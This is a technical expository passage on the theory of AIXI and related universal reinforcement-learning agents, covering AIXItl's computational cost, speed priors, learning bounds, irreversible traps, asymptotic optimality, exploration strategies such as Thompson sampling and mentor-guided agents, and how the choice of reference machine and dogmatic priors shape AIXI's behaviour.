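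"Unlimited computation" therefore has to mean more than unlimited running time. A computer with an oracle for the halting problem, which adding processors cannot provide, could calculate nearly optimal AIXI. With a second oracle, for the halting problem of computers that have the first one, it could calculate exact AIXI under the revised definition.

### How AIXItl works

Hutter proposed AIXItl in the same paper as AIXI, as an agent that a real computer could run, at least in principle. He assumes that some program of at most $l$ bits, using at most $t$ steps per cycle, behaves intelligently enough, and he calls this assumption the very basis of AI. There are finitely many programs of at most $l$ bits, so a computer can run them all. Hutter compares this to monkeys at typewriters, one of whom eventually produces Shakespeare. The hard part is recognising, in limited time, which program behaves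 intelligently enough.

His solution is to make each program output, along with its action, an estimate of the future reward its policy will earn, as expected under the universal prior. A program could output an enormous number, so AIXItl only considers programs with a formal proof that their estimates are never too high. Estimates may be too low, and this makes the scheme workable, because the true value is incomputable but a program can approach it from below.

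The procedure is as follows:

1. Write out every string of up to $l_P$ bits and check whether it is a valid proof, in a fixed system of logic, that some program never overrates itself.
2. Keep the programs for which there is such a proof, and discard any that are longer than $l$ bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program on the history for at most $t$ steps. If a program does not finish, set its reported value to 0.
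4. Take the action of the program that reports the highest value, receive the next observation and reward, and return to step 3.

Suppose AIXItl considers four programs. The first reports a value of 3 and the second reports 5, and both have proofs. The third reports 1,000 but has no proof, so it is discarded at the start. The fourth would earn 8 but can justify reporting only 2. AIXItl takes the second program's action. If a different program reports the highest value in the next cycle, AIXItl will follow that one.

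Hutter proves that AIXItl is at least as good as any program with at most $l$ bits, at most $t$ steps per cycle and a proof of at most $l_P$ bits. "As good" refers to the reported values. After a given history, AIXItl can justify a value at least as high as any such program can. He writes that, roughly speaking, if there is a computable solution to some or all AI problems, AIXItl is such a solution. AIXItl would thus match a machine that outperforms humans, and would take the same time apart from what he calls an "(unfortunately very large) constant factor".

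AIXItl's own program is very short, because its length grows only with the logarithm of $l \cdot t \cdot l_P$, but it takes a very long time to run. In each cycle it runs about $2^l$ programs for $t$ steps each, which takes time of order $t\cdot 2^l$. Before the first cycle, it must also check about $2^{l_P}$ possible proofs, which takes time of order $l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P}$. Hutter expects this initial check to take much longer than all the cycles in any reasonable lifetime combined. A proof about a program has to contain a description of that program, so proofs are normally much longer than the programs they are about.

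### Which policies AIXItl can miss

Hutter points out that the theorem shows AIXItl to be superior only to programs that can justify their actions by reporting a high value. A program might find good actions quickly but need far too long to show that they are good. It could meet the formal condition by always reporting 0, since it would then never overestimate its reward, but that report would give AIXItl no basis for choosing it. Hutter doubts that, above a certain level of complexity, a policy could produce good actions without justifying them in some way, but he concedes that this justification may not yield a useful estimate of reward in a reasonable time.

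Other programs may never overrate themselves even though no proof of this exists, or the shortest proof is longer than $l_P$. A chess program's evaluation of a position may be very reliable in practice, but AIXItl needs a proof that, after any possible history, the evaluation is never too high by the standard of the universal prior.

Switching between programs causes a further difficulty. One policy may lead to situations that suit it, and another then has to take over. Hutter compares this to continuing a chess game that someone else began, which is usually very difficult. He notes that replacing a player with a better one between games is easy, and he expects no problem in environments that divide into separate episodes in the same way.

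In 2003 Hutter expected AIXItl to come closer to AIXI "in some sense" as $t$, $l$ and $l_P$ increase. According to *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AIXItl provably converges to AIXI under certain conditions on how the agent values its future, but the result depends on the strength of the proof system. More computation lets the agent check longer proofs, but it can't supply a proof that doesn't exist in the chosen logic.

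If any finite amount of computation is allowed, the argument is partly right. AIXItl is a complete algorithm, and it matches every policy within its limits whose value can be proved. But besides assuming enough computing power, the argument has to assume that the policies people would call intelligent have such proofs.

### The cost in numbers

The factor $2^l$ grows so fast that the length of the programs matters far more than the speed of the machine.

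| Maximum length of programs | Equivalent in plain text | Approximate value of $2^l$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 12 characters | $10^{30}$ |
| 399 bits | 50 characters | $10^{120}$ |
| 1,000 bits | 125 characters | $10^{301}$ |

At a program length of 100 bits, a computer performing $10^{18}$ operations a second would need about 40,000 years for one cycle, even if each program ran for only one step. If each program ran for a million steps, one cycle would take 40 billion years, about three times the age of the universe.

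The entry for 399 bits marks a physical limit. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe can have performed at most about $10^{120}$ elementary operations since the Big Bang. With that many operations, AIXItl could run each program of up to 399 bits, or about 50 bytes, for only one step in a single cycle. The search for proofs reaches the limit at about 381 bits, so a proof would have to describe a program and show how it behaves after every possible history in fewer than 48 characters.

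Growth in computing power doesn't help much either, since each doubling adds only one bit to $l$. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year and spending about 2.5-fold. Together these would add about 1.9 bits a year, so going from 100 bits to 399 would take more than 150 years.

A short program could be very capable if it learns, because its knowledge can come from its observations and the $l$ bits only have to hold a good learning method. Nobody knows how short such a method could be, but Hutter himself raises the possibility that no short method works in reasonable time. Evolution carried out an enormous computation, and it may have stored results in human genes that significantly guide human reasoning. In that case, he writes, it would be impossible in principle to derive an efficient algorithm from a simple formal definition of AI.

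Hutter's example of encryption shows how much AIXI leaves out by ignoring computation time. RSA encryption uses a public number that is the product of two large secret primes. Finding the primes takes extremely long with the methods he had in mind, but a program that finds them by trial and error can be very short. Decrypting a message is therefore easy for AIXI, because it needs to learn only a few bits of information. AIXItl could not find the primes with any practical amount of preparation. Hutter regards this separation of learning from computation as one of the key insights behind the theory, and he adds that computation time matters in the real world.

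Hutter wrote that AIXItl seems to have moved the AI problem "just to a different level", although he maintained that reducing it to computational questions was a nontrivial result. He wrote that removing the factor $2^l$ while keeping the agent universal "will almost certainly be a very difficult task". Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, still describe brute-force approximations of AIXI as more interesting in theory than in practice, because steady gains in intelligence would require very rapidly growing amounts of computation.

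### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter had already looked for a way to avoid the exponential factor. Levin search, the usual method of searching through programs, runs all of them in parallel and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a fraction $2^{-\ell}$ of the time. If that program solves the problem, Levin search takes up to $2^{\ell}$ times as long to solve it. Levin search also needs a quick way to check answers, so it suits problems such as factoring a number, where one can check the factors by multiplying them.

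Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaces the checking of answers with proofs about programs. His algorithm starts from any program that solves the problem, or from an exact specification of it, and divides its time among three processes:

- The first gets 10% of the time. It goes through all possible proofs, looking for a program that provably gives the same answers as the original and has a provable limit on its running time.
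- The second also gets 10%. It calculates these time limits for the particular input and keeps track of the lowest.
- The third gets the remaining 80%. It runs the program with the lowest limit for 1 step, then starts again with 2 steps, then 4, 8 and so on, changing programs whenever a faster one turns up.

Let $p$ be any program that provably solves the problem, and let $t_p(x)$ be its provable time limit on the input $x$. The total time that Hutter's algorithm takes is then at most

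$$5\,t_p(x)+d_p\cdot T_p(x)+c_p$$

where $T_p(x)$ is the time needed to calculate the limit $t_p(x)$, and $c_p$ and $d_p$ do not depend on the input. The factor of 5 comes from the third process. Restarting with twice as many steps can cost up to four times the limit, and since this process gets only 80% of the time, the four becomes a five.

Matrix multiplication illustrates the guarantee. The school method for multiplying two $n\times n$ tables of numbers takes about $2n^3$ operations, while Volker Strassen's method takes about $n^{2.81}$, times a constant. Given only the school method, Hutter's algorithm would take at most about five times as long as Strassen's on very large tables. In 2002 Hutter did not know whether a method taking about $n^2\log n$ operations was possible. If one did exist, his algorithm would take at most about five times as long as that method, provided the tables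 are large enough and the necessary proofs exist in the chosen logic.

How large inputs must be before the algorithm's overhead becomes negligible depends on the constants $d_p$ and $c_p$. Hutter estimates $d_p$ as $40\cdot 2^{\ell(p)+\ell(t_p)}$, where the exponent is the combined length of the program and its time limit. $c_p$ is exponential in the length of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, $c_p$ is of the order of $10^{309}$ steps. The algorithm thus replaces a huge factor with a huge fixed number of steps, which is negligible only for inputs that take even more steps to process.

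Hutter calls his algorithm for well-defined problems an elegant theoretical solution to the problem of AIXItl's exponential factor. The algorithm needs a program to start from. AIXI is incomputable, so it cannot be that program, but AIXItl can, because it is computable once $t$, $l$ and $l_P$ are fixed. If there is a much faster program that provably behaves like AIXItl, Hutter's algorithm will find it and afterwards run at most about five times slower than that program, apart from the time needed to calculate time limits. The theorem does not establish that such a program exists. Hutter also acknowledges that the algorithm does not help with poorly specified problems, so it depends on AIXI or something like it to define the task.

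Hutter hoped that better theorem provers, or forms of proof that are exponentially faster to check, could shrink the constants. He also noted that researchers had solved some fairly difficult machine learning problems with Levin search despite its own enormous constant. These hopes are reasonable, but a theorem prover that finds long proofs without trying every string of symbols needs a good method for choosing where to look. That method would have to come from outside the algorithm, which searches blindly.

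### Speed priors

Changing the prior can also reduce the computation required. AIXI gives the same weight to two programs of equal length even if one takes a second to produce its output and the other takes longer than the age of the universe. In 2002, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a speed prior, which lowers a program's weight for long running time as well as for length. In a simple version, a program with $\ell$ bits that needs $t$ steps to print the history has the weight $2^{-\ell}/t$, so doubling its running time halves its weight, just as adding one bit would.

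This avoids the halting problem. After a computer has run each program for $T$ steps, any program that has not yet printed the history will get a weight below $2^{-\ell}/T$ if it ever does. Because the weights $2^{-\ell}$ add up to at most 1, all the unfinished programs together contribute no more than $1/T$. The computer can therefore calculate the prior to any accuracy chosen in advance, which is impossible with the universal prior.

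In return, the agent has to assume that its world takes little computation. A hypothesis that needs a trillion steps to reproduce the history is penalised as heavily as if it were 40 bits longer. Each additional bit can double the planning horizon AIXI needs before testing a hypothesis is worthwhile, so an agent with a speed prior may ignore the true hypothesis for a very long time if it is slow to compute. The assumption may be reasonable for the real world, but it gives up a feature of AIXI, whose prior does not depend on how long an environment takes to compute.

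The calculation is also still exponential. Genewein and colleagues mention speed priors as a more realistic variant of AIXI but write that they "remain impractical". The method just described is impractical because a history that contains the results of $n$ fair coin tosses has a prior probability of around $2^{-n}$ or less, and an error of $1/T$ is small by comparison only when $T$ is much larger than $2^n$. For a history with 100 bits of noise, the computer would have to run programs for more than $10^{30}$ steps, and a single photograph from an ordinary camera contains far more noise than that.

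## How much experience AIXI needs in order to learn

Unlimited computing power would remove every obstacle discussed so far, but AIXI would still start out not knowing which environment it is in. It can learn this only from the observations and rewards it receives, and more computation cannot produce more of them. The claim that only computing power is missing therefore also depends on how much experience AIXI needs before it does well.

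### What Solomonoff's bound guarantees

For pure prediction, the answer is very favourable. The error bound for computable sequences extends to a source that produces bits at random, with probabilities $\mu$ that a program can calculate. Let $K(\mu)$ be the length of the shortest such program. Before each bit, let $\mu_t$ be the true probability that it will be a 1, and let $\xi_t$ be the probability that Solomonoff induction gives. Hutter states Solomonoff's 1978 result as

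$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}\big[(\xi_t-\mu_t)^2\big]\;\le\;\tfrac12\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)$$

apart from an additive constant that is the same for every source. The $\mathbf{E}$ stands for an average over the sequences that the source might produce.

The proof resembles the one for computable sequences. The universal prior gives $\mu$ a weight of about $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so $\xi$ gives every string at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it. The logarithm of $\mu/\xi$ is therefore at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$. This logarithm is a sum with one term per bit, and on average each term is at least twice the squared difference between the two predictions. The expected total squared error is therefore at most $\frac{1}{2}K(\mu)\ln 2$.

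A complexity of 1,000 bits allows a total squared error of about 347, and a billion bits allows about $3.5\times10^8$.

This result is strong because it assumes only that a program can calculate the source's probabilities. The source may depend on its entire past and never repeat itself. Noise does not count as error, since the bound compares $\xi_t$ with the true probability, not with the bit that occurs. No other method could do much better in general. If a source prints 1,000 coin tosses and then repeats them forever, every predictor will on average get half of the first 1,000 bits wrong, and $K(\mu)$ for a particular list of tosses is usually only a little over 1,000.

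Hutter gives a similar bound for decisions based on predictions. If noise causes a predictor with knowledge of a 1,000-bit source to make 100,000 mistakes, Solomonoff induction makes at most about 18,000 more, or 18%. When the informed predictor has made 10 million mistakes, the excess is at most 1.7%. Hutter considers sequence prediction solved, apart from computation.

However, the guarantee may be worth little early on. For a computable sequence whose shortest program is $K$ bits long, a predictor that always guesses the likelier bit makes at most $K$ wrong guesses. Each wrong guess at least halves the prior probability of the sequence so far, which can never fall below $2^{-K}$. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that if $K$ is larger than the number of predictions so far, this bound does not exclude an error at every step. If $K$ is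 a billion, that could mean 32 years of errors at one prediction per second.

At a million bits per second, roughly the rate of a modest video stream, a billion predictions take only 17 minutes. But rewards may make up a tiny fraction of those bits, and most of the errors could be in predicting the rewards. The errors could also come late if, for example, a source prints a million zeros before it switches to a complicated pattern.

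### Why the bound does not extend to actions

AIXI's predictions also converge on the truth, but only for the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter explain that AIXI generally does not learn what would have happened if it had acted differently.

The earlier example with two directions shows that AIXI can predict well and still earn much less than it could. If its horizon is too short to justify trying the right, it always goes left and predicts every reward perfectly, even if going right would have earned twice as much.

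In another of Hutter's examples, only one of many possible actions brings a reward, like entering the right code for a lock. Someone who predicts a 40-bit code as it is printed bit by bit makes at most about 40 wrong guesses. An agent that has to try codes gets much less information, because each failure rules out only one of about a trillion possibilities. At one attempt per second, trying them all would take 35,000 years. In general, any agent that does not already know the environment can make up to about $2^{K(\mu)}$ errors, so Hutter concludes that no useful bound on an acting agent's errors can depend on $K(\mu)$ alone.

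He also points out that an agent that has seen a note with the code on it needs hardly any attempts, because the environment is then very simple given the agent's history. Even a bound as large as $2^{K(\mu)}$ becomes useful once early observations contain most of the information about the environment. An agent that can read could learn about many locks this way, but only if somebody has written down the codes.

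### An irreversible trap

Some mistakes can't be corrected. In Hutter's simplest example, the first of two possible actions leads to heaven and the second to hell, where the rewards in every cycle are 1 and 0 respectively. In another environment, the effects are swapped. An agent that knows which environment it is in earns $m$ in $m$ cycles. Any other agent has to guess, and whichever action it picks, it earns nothing in one of the two environments. The first reward reveals which environment it is in, so AIXI predicts perfectly from the second cycle on, but by then its actions no longer have any effect.

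The problem is more realistic if the agent also has a safe option. Suppose going left gives a reward of 0.5 per cycle and leaves both options open, while going right leads through a door that locks behind the agent. With probability $p$ the reward behind the door is 1 forever, and otherwise it is 0 forever. Over $m$ cycles, the agent expects a total reward of $pm$ from going right and $0.5m$ from staying left, so it should go right only if $p$ is greater than one half.

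The decision no longer depends on the horizon. When the agent could come back after a failed trial, a long enough horizon made any trial worthwhile, but when the door locks behind it, a longer horizon only adds more cycles in hell if the trial fails. AIXI never goes in if the program with heaven behind the door is even one bit longer than its rival, because $p$ is then at most 1/3, and it goes in immediately if that program is one bit shorter. In either case, it learns nothing about the door beforehand unless it gets a clue from some other observation.

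### Standards for agents that learn

Since no agent can do well in every environment with traps, researchers have looked for weaker standards. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI meets this standard, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy does.

A policy is self-optimising in a class of environments if its value approaches the best possible value in each of them, even when some other policy chose the actions so far. Hutter proved in 2002 that if any policy is self-optimising in a class, then so is the Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are the environments in that class. Such policies exist for repeated games, classification tasks and many environments in which every situation remains reachable from every other, so that the agent can undo its mistakes. No policy is self-optimising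 in the class of all computable environments, because a history may contain no evidence on whether an untried action leads to permanently high or permanently low reward.

The next two standards come from *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011). They apply to agents that run forever, which have to discount later rewards to keep the total finite. Under geometric discounting, a reward $k$ cycles ahead counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as one now, where $\gamma$ is slightly less than 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, the next 100 cycles carry about 63% of the total weight. The value $V^\pi_\mu(h_t)$ is the weighted average of the rewards that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$ after history $h_t$, and $V^*_\mu(h_t)$ is the highest value any policy could achieve from there.

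A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class,

$$V^*_\mu(h_t)-V^\pi_\mu(h_t)\;\to\;0$$

and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all cycles so far goes to 0. The weak standard permits infinitely many serious mistakes, provided that they take up a shrinking share of the agent's time.

Both standards compare the agent with the best policy from its present position, so an agent that has walked into hell still meets them, because no policy would do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and think it is probably unavoidable for learning in environments with traps. The standards also set no limit on how long learning may take.

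### Why AIXI can stop exploring too soon

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 and returned to the problem in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key to his proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring, and the result holds for every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior. They found this somewhat surprising because people normally assume that such agents balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way.

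For example, say that going left again gives a reward of 0.5, while going right gives 0 before some unknown cycle $k$ and 1 from then on. The prior assigns probability one half to the hypothesis that right never gives a reward, a quarter to $k=1$, an eighth to $k=2$, and so on. A failed trial in cycle $t$ rules out every $k$ up to $t$, so the odds are then $2^t$ to 1 against right ever giving a reward. As in the first example with two directions, a trial is worthwhile only if the horizon exceeds these odds. An agent that always looks 100 cycles ahead will therefore never try right again after a failure in cycle 7 or later, when the odds are at least 128 to 1. If right starts to give a reward in cycle 1,000, the agent will go left forever.

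A different prior would change the numbers but not the outcome. The hypotheses' weights add up to at most 1, so the share left for late values of $k$ shrinks towards zero, while the reward lost by a trial stays the same. A longer fixed horizon would only delay the last trial.

### Limits for every deterministic agent

The problem is not limited to Bayesian agents. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments if a program can calculate the discounting.

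Their proof uses an environment in which one action always gives a reward of ½ and the other always gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop taking the zero-reward action in long runs, because each such run would pull its value well below ½. So after some cycle $T$, it never again repeats that action for long enough to cover a quarter of the total discount weight on future rewards (about 29 cycles when $\gamma=0.99$).

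Lattimore and Hutter then construct a second environment that is identical until $T$, after which a run of this length earns a reward of 1 for every further cycle of the same action. The policy never makes such a run, so it has the same history in both environments and never earns more than ½ per cycle. An agent that took the other action throughout would achieve a value of at least ¾. The gap stays at ¼ or more, however long the agent acts.

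No computable deterministic policy meets even the weak standard, because an environment like the one described earlier can contain the agent's own program and reward only deviations from it. Lattimore and Hutter don't regard this as a serious practical problem, since the world doesn't generally appear to be so hostile. But they add that other learning agents could start an arms race of growing complexity.

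A farsighted agent whose horizon grows in proportion to its age may also face environments where it has to explore for as long as it has already lived, and to repeat explorations of that length indefinitely. For one natural way of discounting that makes the horizon grow like this, Lattimore and Hutter proved that no policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal, however much computation is available.

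With geometric discounting, however, they found a weakly optimal agent. It usually follows the best policy for the first environment on its list that is consistent with its history. In cycle $k$ it also has a $1/k$ chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts $\log k$ cycles. These bursts take up only about 95 of the first million cycles (using natural logarithms), but they keep occurring and eventually become long enough to reveal any important error.

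"Eventually" can be an extremely long time. Suppose a large reward follows only one particular sequence of 20 left and right moves. A random sequence has about a one in a million chance of matching it, and by cycle $n$ the agent has spent only about $\tfrac12(\ln n)^2$ cycles on bursts of random moves. If it relied on these bursts alone, it could expect its first match only when $n$ had more than 600 digits.

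### Agents that keep exploring

Thompson sampling is a less haphazard fix. Thompson proposed it in 1933 for choosing among gambles with unknown odds, and Leike, Lattimore and colleagues adapted it to general environments in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016). The agent picks one environment at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts as if it were the true one. After roughly one horizon, it picks again. In the example with odds of 128 to 1, AIXI never goes right again, but about once in 129 draws Thompson sampling still picks a hypothesis in which going right is rewarded.

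*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains why this works by sorting the environments the agent might pick according to the rewards they predict. Some have a best policy that also does well in the true environment, so picking them does no harm. Others predict more reward than is available, and the agent discovers this when it follows the policy that is best for them. The rest predict too little reward, and the agent finds them less credible whenever it follows a good policy and earns more than they predict.

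Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best possible value goes to 0. They also showed that the agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because it still occasionally picks false hypotheses and loses reward each time it tests one. If the environment always lets the agent recover from its mistakes, and the agent's discounting meets some mild conditions, then its average loss per cycle compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start also goes to 0.

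Other agents explore to gain information. Lattimore and Hutter's BayesExp does so whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a slowly falling threshold, and it is weakly asymptotically optimal under suitable discounting. Sunehag and Hutter's *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) instead describes agents that seek the best rewards they still consider possible, but its guarantee covers only finite or compact classes of environments.

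It remained unclear whether any agent that sometimes acts at random could meet the strong standard in all computable environments. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) shows that one such agent, Inq, does so if its horizon is bounded. Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, explores more often when it expects to learn more about its environment by exploring.

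These agents differ from AIXI in how they decide to explore, and more computing power would not turn AIXI into one of them. This counts against Hutter's statement that AIXI reduces the conceptual problems of AI to computational ones, at least if we expect an intelligent agent to eventually learn to act well in every computable environment.

### The danger of trying everything

There is a good reason not to demand asymptotic optimality of an agent. In the example with the locked door, an asymptotically optimal agent can't stay on the left forever, because heaven might be behind the door, and the agent would then miss half of the possible reward in every cycle. It has to go through the door at some point, and if hell is on the other side, it can never leave.

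Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) turned this into a general theorem in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They assume that the true environment has no heaven, meaning that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must then keep testing every computable policy in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. As a result, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent.

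The event they have in mind is the agent's destruction. Suppose that an experiment has a one in a thousand chance of destroying the agent each time. It survives 1,000 such experiments with a probability of about 37% and 10,000 with a probability of about 0.005%. The only escape is for the opportunities to run out, so that the agent can no longer destroy itself even if it tries. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, since an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its ability to act before this was true. (They accept that the word does not suit a chess program.)

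Much of reinforcement learning avoids the issue by assuming that agents can recover from every mistake. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested what happens to trained agents when this assumption fails. As the tasks became less reversible, all the model-free methods that learned without resets got stuck in the trap more often, including some designed for safety. Standard methods continued to learn if the environment reset after each episode. One method that used a model of its environment also got stuck while exploring, but its final policy crossed the dangerous region fast enough to avoid getting trapped. The guarantees in the theorems don't apply to any of these agents, so the results are evidence of how dangerous traps are for ordinary learners but don't test asymptotic optimality.

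Cohen and colleagues recommend leaving exploration to someone who already knows the environment. Their agent, Mentee, sometimes lets a mentor choose its actions, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. In a simple test environment with traps and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) takes a similar approach because, without further assumptions, an agent can't tell whether an untried action will lead to a very good outcome or a disaster. A mentor supplies knowledge that the agent could not safely get alone, however fast it computed.

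### A universal agent without a model

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, showed that an agent can come close to the strong standard without modelling its environment. Their agent, AIQI, applies universal induction directly to its own future rewards. For each available action, it predicts the discounted total of these rewards over a fixed number of cycles. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small fixed probability it acts at random.

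Kim and Lee proved that AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, meaning that the gap between its value and the best possible value eventually stays within any margin ε chosen in advance. The agent's settings depend on that margin. For $\gamma=0.99$ and a margin of 0.1, the theorem holds if the agent takes one random action in 10,000 and predicts 917 cycles ahead. The random actions are essential for margins below ¼, because no deterministic policy can meet the guarantee there.

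The theorem requires a "grain of truth", which for an ordinary Bayesian agent means that its hypotheses include the true environment. AIQI's hypotheses must include the true probabilities of its future rewards, which depend on its later actions and therefore on its predictions. Kim and Lee satisfy this condition with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that can answer questions about agents that consult it. They also tested a computable approximation of AIQI.

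AIXI is self-optimising whenever any policy is, so it can learn from a history that another agent produced. AIQI may fail to learn from such a history, because it can end up predicting the rewards the other agent would get by continuing to act in its own way. AIQI's random actions are also a risk in a world with traps. If one of two available actions were fatal in every cycle, the agent in the example above would take it by accident after about 20,000 cycles on average.

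### Whether AIXI can be blamed for failing

Hutter replies to results like these that AIXI may count as optimal by construction, because no other policy has a higher expected reward under its prior. Statisticians accept similar reasoning for a row of slot machines with unknown odds, where many regard the exact Bayesian solution as optimal simply because it follows from a reasonable prior. Hutter also argues that failing at a task that no policy can solve should not count against AIXI, and that a single wrong decision made with too little information should count little against any agent.

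This convincingly answers the problem of traps. No agent can tell heaven from hell without evidence, and any agent certain to find heaven eventually will also enter hell if that is what is behind the door. The theorem about destruction even suggests that sometimes refusing to explore is sensible.

The reply can also justify not making trials that risk little and can be reversed. Leike and colleagues describe a set of slot machines in which the first always pays slightly less than 1, one of the others always pays exactly 1, and the rest pay nothing. With 100 other machines, a horizon of 100 cycles and a first machine that pays 0.99, the Bayesian agent stays with the first machine and earns 1 less in total than an agent that knows which machine is best. Thompson sampling searches for the best machine and earns about 50 less.

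In this case the Bayesian agent is right to stop because each of the other machines really is equally likely to be the best one. AIXI has no such information about its environment. It sets its odds by the lengths of programs on its reference machine, and Leike and Hutter showed that it may never explore enough to overcome a bias in those odds.

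## Whether the prior over programs is a neutral starting point

AIXI's equation contains a reference machine $U$, which someone has to choose. There are infinitely many universal machines, and the length of a hypothesis depends on which one is used, so AIXI is a family of agents, one for each machine. This is a problem for premise 3 of the argument, which says that AIXI's definition leaves no gaps for later research to fill. Hutter called AIXI a theory "without adjustable parameters" and saw strong arguments that it is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". To keep premise 3, its defenders need either a good reason to choose one machine or a proof that the choice hardly matters.

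### The invariance theorem

The usual defence is that the choice hardly matters, because any universal machine can imitate any other. Let $u$ be an interpreter, a program that makes machine $V$ behave like machine $U$. Then $V(up)=U(p)$ for every program $p$, so anyone who has a program for $U$ can put $u$ in front of it and run it on $V$. The shortest program for an object $x$ on $V$ is therefore at most $\ell(u)$ bits longer than the shortest one on $U$:

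$$K_V(x)\;\le\;K_U(x)+\ell(u)$$

There is also an interpreter in the other direction, so the two complexities never differ by more than the length of the longer interpreter, whatever the object is. This is the invariance theorem.

The choice of universal machine has a limited effect on a passive predictor. Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error is proportional to the complexity of the source, so if a new machine needs a 100-bit interpreter to run the old one's programs, the bound rises by at most about 35.

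However, the order in which one chooses the machine and the data matters. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains that for any two fixed machines, the complexities per bit converge as the sequences get longer. If one fixes the sequence first and then picks the machines, the difference can be arbitrarily large. For example, given a record of a million coin tosses, one could build a machine that prints the record if its input starts with a 0, and otherwise passes the rest of the input to an ordinary machine. This machine is universal because it can run any ordinary program with a 1 added in front. Yet it gives the record a prior probability of at least one half, while an ordinary machine gives it about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) uses a similar contrast between a "nice" and a "bad" machine to show how drastic the dependence on the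 machine can be.

Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for any short sequence, one can choose a machine that predicts any continuation one wants. They consider this a problem only for short sequences, because the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate.

### Why the theorem helps an agent less

An agent may never receive the data that would correct its prior. In the earlier example with two directions, the program that rewards going right is 2 bits longer than the alternative, so AIXI explores only if more than $2^2=4$ cycles remain.

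Suppose another reference machine makes that program 4 bits longer and leaves the length of the competing program unchanged. The difference is then 6 bits, and the threshold rises to 64 cycles. If the program becomes 100 bits longer, the threshold is $2^{102}$, or about $5\times10^{30}$ cycles. At a billion cycles per second, that would take more than 10,000 times the age of the universe.

| Bits added to the program that rewards going right | Horizon above which AIXI tries the right | Most that a predictor's error bound can rise |
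|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 64 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 4,096 | 3.5 |
| 100 | $5\times10^{30}$ | 35 |

Extra bits add to the predictor's error bound, but they multiply the agent's horizon. The predictor also sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so it can correct its mistakes. AIXI can't do the same here, because going left never changes the odds between the two programs. *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* (2013) warns that an agent may need many actions before its history is long enough to neutralise an arbitrary choice of machine, but in this example no number of steps to the left is enough.

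A difference of 100 bits is also small. It is about 12 characters of text, and an interpreter for one practical programming language written in another is far longer.

### The dogmatic prior

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter take any computable policy $\pi$, even a poor one such as always going left, and construct a prior that makes AIXI follow it.

Let $\xi$ be the mixture of all environments under an ordinary universal prior. Leike and Hutter define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever takes a different action, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 forever. They then combine the two, for some small number $\varepsilon$:

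$$\xi' := \tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is still a universal prior, because every environment in $\xi$ keeps a positive weight. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent starts with about 99% probability on $\nu$ and 1% on $\xi$. While it follows $\pi$, both make the same predictions, so no observation can change these probabilities.

Suppose the agent considers another action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the highest possible value is 1. But under $\xi$ the agent would go to hell with a probability of 99%, which leaves an expected value of less than 0.01. The agent therefore keeps following $\pi$ as long as the expected value of $\pi$ is more than 0.01.

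Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior. In one of their examples, the agent earns a reward of 1 for every bit it predicts correctly, and the policy $\pi$ predicts only every third bit correctly. AIXI then earns an average of 1/3 per bit, although it could earn 1/2 by tossing a coin. With a row of slot machines, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI playing any one machine that has a nonzero expected payout. The same construction applies to Bayesian reinforcement learning agents in general.

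The invariance theorem does not prevent this problem. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, a 7-bit interpreter is enough for the dogmatic machine to run programs written for the ordinary one. Switching a passive predictor to the dogmatic machine would raise its error bound by only about 2.4. But the same switch can make AIXI follow an arbitrary policy for as long as that policy yields a little reward.

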